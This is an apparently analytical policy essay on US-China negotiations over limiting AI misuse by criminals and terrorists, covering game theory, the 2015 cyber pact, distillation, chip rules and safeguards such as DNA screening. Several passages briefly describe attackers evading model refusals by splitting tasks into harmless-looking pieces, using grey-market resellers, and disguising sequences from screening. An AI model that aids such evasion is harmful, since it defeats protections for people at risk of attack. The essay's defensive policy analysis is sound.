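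| 4 | restrict: −2; hold out: −4 | restrict: −12; hold out: −10 | do as the other side does |
| 8 | restrict: −2; hold out: 0 | restrict: −16; hold out: −10 | hold out in both cases |

If the other side restricts, a government gets −2 by restricting and −8 + g by holding out, so it should restrict if g is below 6. If the other side does not restrict, the government gets −8 − g by restricting and −10 by holding out, so it should restrict only if g is below 2.

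**When g is below 2**, each government adopts restrictions whether or not the other does. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel", with each country acting for its own security "regardless of what the other does". Talks can still make the restrictions work better. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). MacCarthy and Schonander think that each government would have kept humans in control of nuclear weapons even without the 2024 statement, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

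Talks can also change how much harm a government expects from a catastrophe, and both thresholds rise and fall with that estimate. A government that put the harm at 10 instead of 100 would restrict unconditionally only if g were below 0.2, and would never restrict if g were above 0.6. Sharing test results could therefore matter more than any promise, because the results could change a government's estimate.

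**When g is between 2 and 6**, each government restricts only if it is at least (g − 2)/4 confident that the other will. That threshold is 25% when g is 3, 50% when g is 4 and 75% when g is 5. Political scientists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit for fear that another will leave first. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the Stag Hunt to explain why states can fail to reach an outcome they all want most.

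Talks can do the most good in this range because neither side wants to break a promise that it expects the other to keep, so the talks only have to make the promises believable. Jervis suggested inspections, and splitting a large bargain into small steps so that each side can see how the other behaves before it risks much. Sheehan adds that officials who meet regularly can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk, even if they cannot take its word that it will act. Outside evidence helps too. Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in Jewish World Review. This should make Americans somewhat more confident that China takes the danger seriously, although publishing research does not itself restrict access to AI.

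Confidence also depends on what each side believes about the other's g. If Washington thinks Beijing's g is 8, it will expect Beijing to hold out and will hold out too, even if g is actually 4 for both. As Jervis pointed out, no leader can bind a successor, so some doubt remains however well the talks go.

**When g is above 6**, each government prefers to hold out whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both restricted. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side would be willing to sign an agreement and then break it, so talks have to make cheating less attractive. Repeating the choice can do this. Suppose that g is 8 and the two governments face the same choice every year. A cheater gains 2 in the first year, but if the other side then stops restricting, the cheater loses 8 in every later year compared with keeping the agreement. This deters cheating only if the other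 side can detect it and the cheater's advantage is not so large that later years stop mattering. The threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a rougher way to deter cheating, since an advantage is worth less if a rival can destroy it.

The results also depend on the assumed probabilities. If models from third countries kept the risk at 7% even when both governments restricted, each would want to cheat whenever g was above 1. Suppose instead that the risk fell from 10% to 4% when one government restricted and to 2% when both did. With g at 4, each would prefer to let the other restrict, but would restrict if the other refused. This is the game of Chicken, in which both sides have a reason to look stubborn. The source of attackers' models may therefore matter as much as trust between the two governments.

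### Relative gains and the security dilemma

The argument so far assumes that each government cares only about its own result, which scholars of international relations call an interest in absolute gains. A government interested in relative gains also cares how its result compares with its rival's. In a passage reproduced by the Open University, Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist, argued that even large benefits for both sides will not get states to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

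In the example, this worry makes g count for more. A government that holds out alone gains g while its rival loses g, which opens a gap of 2g. If the government values the gap as much as its own gain, holding out is worth 3g to it. The thresholds then fall from 2 and 6 to about 0.7 and 2. A government that cared only about the gap would ignore the catastrophe, because it harms both sides equally.

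Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the situation was not already a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this example, they matter much less only when g is small. If g is 0.5, each government still chooses to restrict, regardless of what the other does. If g is 4, the worry about relative gains turns a problem of reassurance into one in which each side prefers to cheat.

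Project Glasswing raised the same issue in practice. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. With access, Chinese institutions could have repaired flaws that criminals might otherwise exploit, possibly against Americans too, but they would also have gained a tool for finding flaws in American systems. The industry analyst Paul Triolo called giving them access "politically radioactive", according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

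Jervis defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. It can arise even when neither side wants to harm the other. Tracking AI chips is an example. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to track chips so that terrorists cannot get them, and they hope that China will follow. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the tracking system would also be used to hold China back, and so refuse to take part.

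Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. In the example, the upper threshold depends on what a cheater gains, and the lower one on what the honest side loses. If the honest side lost only 1 when g was 4, it would restrict even if the other side did not. A country that can quickly repair its software and contain an outbreak can therefore take more risks for an agreement.

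People who feel threatened may also overlook the option of both sides holding back. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compares what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did and if both did, but leaves out the case in which neither did.

### Why the two camps disagree about g

People who want to win an AI race and people who want to negotiate limits both accept that AI is dangerous. They disagree more about what the leader would gain. Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). Some advocates of racing expect the first country with sufficiently powerful AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other country. In their view,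 g is enormous and there may be no later years in which to punish a cheater.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show that this view amounts to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they argue that it overestimates the benefits of winning and neglects the risks. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and they argue that racing could make sense only if the rival is certain to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far better than any human, as a "trust dilemma", also called a Stag Hunt.

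*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models such a race between two states that can each pause or continue, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they continue. It finds the same three situations as in the example above, and a fourth in which the leader pauses while the state behind tries to overtake. A pause was easier to sustain when the winner's prize was smaller, and hardest to sustain when the two states were almost level.

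All three papers are about whether to build the most powerful AI at all. Governments would give up much less by limiting misuse by non-state actors, so g should be smaller. A government loses very little by stopping strangers from getting help with deadly viruses, and it can keep hacking tools from the public while its own agencies go on using them. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a voluntary moratorium on AI development unrealistic because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, but treats keeping such capabilities from terrorists as an interest that all countries share. Trump's remarks about the race are therefore compatible with Bessent's wish for a protocol on non-state actors.

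Open-weight models are the hardest case, because g is unlikely to be the same for both countries. If it were 4 for the United States and 7 for China, China would hold out whatever the United States did. The United States would restrict if China did, but restricting alone would leave it worse off than holding out, so neither would restrict and the risk would stay at 10%. More trust between the two governments would not change this. China would restrict only if it came to see the danger as greater, received something in return, or was offered a limit covering so few models that Chinese companies could accept it.

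## The arguments against negotiating

American critics of a deal on AI misuse expect China to break its promises, or to catch up during the talks. Chinese critics suspect that Washington wants those promises in order to stop China from catching up. Most of these objections are stronger against binding limits than against an exchange of views, though concern about leaking secrets applies to any meeting.

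### Whether Beijing would keep its word

China has already promised the United States that it would refrain from one kind of hacking, and American officials concluded that it broke the promise. Xi and Barack Obama made the agreement during a state visit to Washington in September 2015. Like the AI understandings of September 2026, it came with a regular dialogue and a hotline.

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the terms. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each would answer the other's requests for help in investigating malicious activity from its territory. Senior officials would meet by the end of 2015, and twice a year after that, to review how quickly and well each side had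 responded. Unlike the 2026 texts on AI, the 2015 text lists the ministries that would take part. It does not provide for inspections or penalties.

The clause about intent barred only theft for profit, because Washington wanted to go on spying for national security. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* pointed out that theft for any other purpose remained outside the deal, and that neither government wanted to give up such theft. Stealing files from a defence contractor could therefore be a violation or ordinary espionage, depending on what the thieves did with them. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) called the result a "grey zone".

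Beijing agreed under pressure. The US Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people who profited from such theft. By that summer the administration seemed ready to sanction state-owned companies and senior officials. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief, that sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) report in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that some observers immediately doubted that the army shared Xi's intentions.

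Nine months later the deal looked like a success. The American security company FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, and traced 262 intrusions to them since early 2013. Of these, 182 hit American organisations. The number of intrusions under way fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Private security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its pledge, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

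FireEye's own report, *Redline Drawn* (2016), dated the start of the decline in Chinese hacking to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the army and campaign against corruption, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. It found a further drop just before Xi's visit, but the decline was already under way. After the deal, 13 groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, and one was still collecting files on navigational software from an American technology company in March 2016.

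The count also cannot show whether China kept the agreement. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, noted that the hackers might have become better at hiding or choosier about targets, and that the victims might have improved their defences. Even a real decline would not prove compliance, because the deal covered only theft for commercial advantage and FireEye counted break-ins. And the monthly figures cover intrusions in progress, so one that lasted a year presumably appears twelve times, and the total would fall if victims simply found and removed old intruders.

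American officials grew less satisfied. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble. In 2018 Admiral Mike Rogers, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told senators that hackers based in China had "sustained" their theft of business secrets, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China Violated Obama-Xi Agreement to Halt Cyber Theft*. That spring the US Trade Representative accused China of violating the agreement. The State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" the matter, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*.

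In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official who had also run cybersecurity policy at the White House, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and, according to Bloomberg, that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year. China's Foreign Ministry denied the accusation. But Joyce also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" after the deal, as South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* reported. In The Hill's *NSA official*, he defended the choice of an agreement over sanctions because it had "a marked effect on how the Chinese were behaving".

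Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the relapse. Beijing may never have meant to stop. It was already moving this work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, and the agreement let it take diplomatic credit for the lull. Or it may have decided the deal was no longer worth honouring after the first Trump administration restricted Chinese investment and imposed tariffs. The timing slightly favours the first explanation. Joyce saw the behaviour worsen from late 2017, while the main tariffs on Chinese goods began only in July 2018, and Rogers described the theft as continuing rather than resuming. But relations were already worsening in 2017, so the second explanation remains possible.

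This record is a reason to doubt some Chinese promises, but not all of them. Under threat of sanctions, China made a vague promise to give up something valuable, and the Americans had no good way to prove a breach. A promise that Chinese state hackers will not use AI to steal from companies would have all the same faults, and Washington should expect China to break it too. Beijing would give up far less by keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists, so it would have less reason to cheat.

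Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it contained shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That seems right, but those requirements are demanding. Wagman also holds that restraint makes sense only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, and the 2015 agreement gave neither side much reason for confidence.

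### Leaks, lost time and the American lead

Officials who compare ways of testing AI models have to describe what the tests look for. A good test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks is partly a description of an effective cyberattack, and a government that knows its rival's tests can train a model to pass them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats such leaks as a risk of cooperation that varies with the subject. It favours joint work on verification methods and shared protocols, where each side risks revealing less.

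Former American officials reply that information flows in both directions. Some of them defended the new dialogue at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called talking a matter of "self-preservation". She said talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going", including what has worked there and what has failed. A country that stays away, she said, also loses the chance to understand the other's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it".

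This is a strong argument for an American audience, particularly from someone whose job was to keep technology out of Chinese hands, but it would not reassure Beijing. If the Americans come to learn about Chinese weaknesses, Chinese officials have good reason to send people who know little and will say little. The talks so far have mostly involved economic officials. Talks are also a poor source of technical facts. Reuters learned a good deal about Chinese training methods from some 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Officials on both sides can add what such documents rarely contain, such as which dangers worry their superiors and what they would do in a crisis, without giving much away.

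The best evidence for the complaint that talks buy China time also comes from 2015. If Segal and Laskai's first explanation is correct, Beijing used the agreement to avoid sanctions while it moved its hackers into a better-hidden service. But delay hurts the United States only if it holds something back while it talks, as it did with sanctions in 2015. Even in 2018, Joyce did not think the moment for those sanctions had passed. In 2026 the United States has kept chip controls out of the AI talks and tightened them three days before a summit.

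A critic could blame the long delay over chip rules on the wish for good relations. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on the global sale of AI chips, then did nothing until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), published in The Korea Times. Reuters blames the department, which faced accusations of ignoring smuggling, rather than the negotiations.

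Some Americans, including Bessent, argue that staying ahead protects the country better than any agreement could. After the Shenzhen summit, Reuters reported, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The argument has some merit, because whoever has the strongest model can find software flaws first and repair them, as Project Glasswing set out to do.

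But an American lead also means that the strongest tools available to attackers are American, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary on the September talks, Imran Khalid points out that Anthropic caught the intruders, not any export rule. Khalid argues that rules on what AI companies must detect, log and report might have helped, but only if both governments wrote them. A lead also does little to protect against an engineered virus, which an attacker might design with a model a year out of date.

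The US and China can also negotiate without slowing AI development. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accept that neither country is ready to slow down but still think the two have plenty to discuss. Bessent's conduct fits that view. The US lead in AI is a serious reason to refuse a pause in development, but a weak reason to refuse rules on who may get help with pathogens.

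### Chinese objections

Beijing has long experience of arms control proposals from countries that were ahead of it. In 1963 it denounced the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the following year, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. A Chinese official could easily see limits on AI the same way. Khalid says that asking China to forgo capabilities the United States is already using "is not a negotiating position".

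Whether a limit would freeze the American lead depends on its form. The leading country would reach a ceiling on dangerous capabilities first, and the other could keep catching up until it reached the ceiling too. A ban on releasing the strongest open-weight models would fall mostly on Chinese companies. The worst form for China would be a rule that let each country keep what it had and forbade anything new. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked this way, recognising as nuclear powers only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. American negotiators could answer the objection by proposing a ceiling that their own companies would reach before Chinese ones.

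China also complains that Washington asks for its cooperation while restricting its access to chips. The Chinese delegation said so in Geneva in 2024, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said much the same in November 2026. The usual American answer is that the two policies have the same purpose, since chips that train a dangerous model are themselves a danger. That answer is consistent, but it gives Beijing no reason to cooperate, because if Chinese AI is the danger, Washington will want the restrictions however well China behaves.

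A related suspicion is that "safety" is a pretext. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that before the New York talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Yet Khalid describes the conditions that came from Beijing through a state broadcaster's commentary account as procedural, beginning with joint definitions. The request for joint definitions suggests that Beijing has not dismissed the whole subject as a trick.

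American texts give the suspicion some support. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned companies about Chinese copying of their models and stressed the threat to "U.S. technological leadership". That would be a commercial and strategic loss, so a Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the agencies regard China's progress as the problem.

But a proposal can serve its author's interests and still be sound. The Soviet Union would have been foolish to refuse better locks on its warheads just because an American had suggested them. Beijing can check whether a proposed rule is a pretext by asking whether it binds American companies as tightly as Chinese ones, and whether Washington would still want it if China were ahead. A requirement to check the identity of people seeking help with viruses passes these tests easily, but a requirement to report every large chip purchase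 to an American agency does not.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation appeals to companies that are short of computing power. A team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then train on it as often as it likes, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They published the method in November 2024. Distillation is legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

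On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, the American government made its case in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They conceded that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique" but objected to the scale and the methods. They said the companies bought access through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. The agencies judged that the Chinese government "likely" knew.

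They advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected distillation.

The general charge is plausible, but some of the details are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek copied other models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the stated period and after R1, which was released in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind and got the dates wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b as one of Moonshot's sources, though it is an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt.

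The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Moonshot credits its own architecture. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, whom Khalid quotes, thought Moonshot had not had time to train K3 on Fable 5's data. That is a good argument unless Moonshot had earlier access, and since access was "restored", somebody apparently had it before July. Six days after the advisory, Khalid wrote that the administration had still published no proof.

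US Commerce Department officials had already raised the issue in July, telling Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It also said it was open to acting where the conduct really was theft, according to an American official familiar with the exchange, but it made no concrete commitment. After Washington threatened sanctions, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said publicly on 27 July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported.

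Some prominent American developers do build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But a company that publishes its model's weights has generally invited others to build on them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the weights of their leading models. Pointing to these American products rebuts the charge that copying is shameful, but not the charge that Chinese companies broke their contracts and disguised who they were.

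Distillation's importance to the talks depends on how much of China's progress it explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the American view is right, a promise to stop distilling would be a major concession, and Beijing will not make it in talks about terrorists.

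### Chips and the Shenzhen summit

On Monday 16 November 2026, as Trump set out for China, the Commerce Department issued a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to import advanced AI chips, because the department sees a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will end up in China. Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The rule closes a gap that had let Chinese developers use chips in other countries that they could not buy in China.

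The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

Guo Jiakun responded the next day, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promising countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). A deadline on a minerals deal was also close, Stan (2026) noted in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. This would have been a very good time for Beijing to call off talks on AI if it had wanted to punish Washington.

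Xi went to the airport to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After the meeting, Bessent announced the understanding on military AI and told CNBC that agreeing that no major military operation should start without a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

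He is right about that pledge, at least as he described it. Neither country gives up chips, models or customers by making it, and nobody has proposed a way to check compliance. But safety and competition are still connected. Chinese companies would lose users under a limit on open-weight models, and shared testing could reveal how strong each country's models are. The promised exchange on AI also does not seem to have taken place as a separate session in November. No published source connects that to the chip rule, but in Shenzhen the two governments showed only that they can quarrel about chips and still agree on something that requires little of them.

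### Whether linking the issues helps

Issue linkage can persuade a government to agree when it would otherwise refuse. In the earlier example where China gained 7 units by holding out, a concession worth slightly more than 1 would have been enough to make it match American restraint. The difficulty is finding a concession that one side values and the other is willing to make.

Linking sanctions to the theft of secrets worked in 2015, at least for a while. The United States threatened sanctions for the same conduct it asked China to stop. Xi's visit set a natural deadline, and Obama could withhold the sanctions without giving anything up. Three years later, the first Trump administration demanded an end to state-sponsored hacking of companies as a condition for easing the trade war. That tied the hacking to a much larger dispute where each side had many other reasons to be stubborn. It also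 gave Beijing reason to think that good behaviour on one subject would not bring relief on the rest.

The record of using chips as leverage is discouraging, though they look like the obvious source of it today. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing told customs officers not to admit the chips and companies to hold their orders. Khalid concludes that the US made the concession after China had stopped needing the chips. In November 2026 Bessent remarked on a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its wish to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

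Khalid's conclusion goes a little too far. Chinese companies were still renting the best American chips in other countries' data centres, since otherwise the new rule would have had nothing to stop. Access to those chips would be a real inducement. But two American administrations have declined to discuss chip controls, so Beijing cannot get them lifted by anything it does on AI safety, and Washington gains no leverage from China's desire for the chips.

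Thorbecke would keep AI safety entirely separate from the economic contest. That is the better course for the modest steps now being discussed, such as warning each other about incidents, because both sides benefit without either having to make concessions in return. This separation will be hard to maintain while the same few officials handle all the subjects. They will also be tempted to start with the easiest one. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

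Distillation may be the exception, because part of that dispute is about misuse. The grey market of transfer stations that hides Chinese companies copying a model can also hide criminals who have lost their accounts. American companies want it closed, and Chinese officials have said they could act against outright theft. The two governments could pursue the intermediaries together without agreeing on whether distillation is wrong. But Chinese developers would lose a cheap source of training data, and Beijing would probably want something in return, most likely chips.

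## Limits on access by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors

Neither government has published the protocol that Bessent promised in May 2026 for keeping models away from non-state actors. Officials, companies and researchers have suggested many measures it could include. Most would leave the daily work to companies, while the governments would agree on what the companies should look for. They differ widely in how much each side would have to reveal.

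### Tests and safeguards before release

Under common testing, developers in both countries would check each new frontier model before release for the same dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a nerve agent or breaking into a water company's control systems. A developer whose model crossed an agreed threshold would add safeguards or hold the model back. The governments would exchange the list of abilities, the thresholds and perhaps the results, but not the models.

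The American part of such a scheme is voluntary. Companies can submit closed models to the US government for review before release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that this depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". Beijing would therefore have to run its own tests, and the two governments would have to agree that both sets measured the same thing. Bessent's description of the plan in May is unlikely to have made that agreement easier. He said the United States would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

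An exchange of test results would probably teach Beijing more than Washington, because anyone can download and test the leading Chinese models, while Chinese testers cannot examine the leading American models as closely. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American and British government testers rated the hacking skills of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American models, but found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks.

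Tests can also miss some of what a model can do. Webster points out that Mythos found the software flaws with the help of a team of security experts and Anthropic's computing power. A patient attacker might likewise get more out of a model than its testers did.

Minimum safeguards would be simpler to agree on. The governments would need to settle and share only a short list of requests that every model must refuse. Developers would leave the relevant material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, and filter requests to their online services. An attacker refused in one country would then be refused in the other. The list would be less effective against attackers who split a job into harmless-looking pieces, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

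### Identity checks and DNA orders

Companies could also check who their customers are before helping them with virology or with finding software flaws. No personal information would have to leave either country unless the companies exchanged lists of people they had banned. China already does much of this at home, since going online there involves several layers of identity verification, according to Webster. It is less clear whether Chinese companies would check foreign customers as carefully.

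Identity checks would stop casual offenders and make it harder for banned users to return, but they would not stop someone with a stolen identity or a qualified scientist who intended harm. Users could also avoid the checks by buying access to American models from grey-market resellers, unless the AI companies verified the final user.

Screening DNA orders works at a later stage, when an attacker tries to buy the pieces of DNA usually needed to build a virus. The supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and vet the buyer. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have included Chinese companies. Washington and Beijing could make screening compulsory. They would need to share a list of sequences to flag, and ideally warnings about refused buyers, because an attacker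 can split an order between suppliers in different countries.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the best agreement available to the two governments. It works whichever model gave the advice, including an open-weight model without its safeguards, and it costs AI companies nothing. But it does nothing about cyberattacks or most chemical weapons, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser can avoid the suppliers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools for designing proteins could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. The software's makers then improved it, and screening would need regular updates of this kind.

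### Police work and threat reports

Police in one country could ask the other for the account records, payment details and server logs behind an attack, and ask it to arrest the suspects. There is some precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* mentions Sino-American agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency, which extortionists usually use to collect their money. The two countries have also had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001, but they have no extradition treaty.

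Police cooperation starts after the harm is done, and it fails when a government tolerates the criminals. Beijing could also use it to hunt dissidents, because it applies the word "terrorist" broadly. Restricting cooperation to a list of specific crimes that both countries punish, such as extorting money from hospitals, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

Threat reports describe attackers' methods, such as how they got past a model's refusals or which resellers they used. American companies already publish some of these reports. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and gradually sharing more, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Reports help most when attackers move between companies, as the platform that gave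 life scientists hidden access to Claude did.

Other attackers could learn what to avoid from a report on how a company caught one of them, particularly if the report reaches a government whose own hackers may be among those caught. A company could reduce this risk by describing an attacker's method only after fixing the weakness the attacker used, and by keeping its detection methods secret.

### Laboratories that "police themselves"

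In September 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and to share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The proposal would leave limits on access almost entirely to the companies. The report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, relied on one anonymous source briefed on the discussions. The source also said that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and was worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. A White House official said that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September", though the two sides did discuss AI in New York on the 20th.

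Reuters did not say what the laboratories would share or what would happen to one that shared nothing. The proposal does not appear in what the two governments published about AI that month. It probably means that each laboratory would monitor its own service for hackers, ban them, and warn the other laboratories. That would suit the administration, which was urging G20 members that same week to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.

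China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that a rule written now could hold because so few companies train frontier models. It counts three American laboratories behind most frontier training runs and six comparable Chinese ones.

American and Chinese AI companies have good reasons not to share information about misuse with each other. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, so an American company would have to assume that anything it shared could reach Chinese intelligence agencies. The techniques that detect extortionists' fake accounts also detect fake accounts used for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. American companies are unlikely to explain these techniques to the Chinese companies they suspect of distilling their models.

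A laboratory can monitor only what runs on its own servers. If it publishes its model's weights, it cannot see what people do with the downloaded copies, so most of the useful warnings would come from the American side. The laboratories could still trade descriptions of criminal groups and of flaws they had already fixed, which would take little effort and be mildly useful. Self-policing would be very weak as the main defence against non-state attackers.

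### Which exchanges would help an attacker or a competitor

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. It draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, mostly from governments and companies. Researchers read them in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they described. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed any differences until they agreed.

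They found strong overlap on making AI reliable, telling users more about the systems they use, consulting outside experts, and using AI itself to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model testing and licensing, and weak on disclosing information and controlling inputs such as computing power. This suggests the two governments would agree more easily on common tests than on regular reports.

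The United States and China also approached testing differently. A Chinese state think tank put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much more AI would help someone make a weapon than the internet already did. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that officials agree on which abilities to test for, and that a subgroup work on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. Both countries' documents stress the danger of model weights being stolen, so preventing such theft could be a starting point.

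The American evidence is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese evidence may now understate the overlap. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons, and a later draft dropped it, but the 2025 governance framework warns of both kinds of weapon. The method is also limited because public documents show what a government worries about but not what it would tell a rival.

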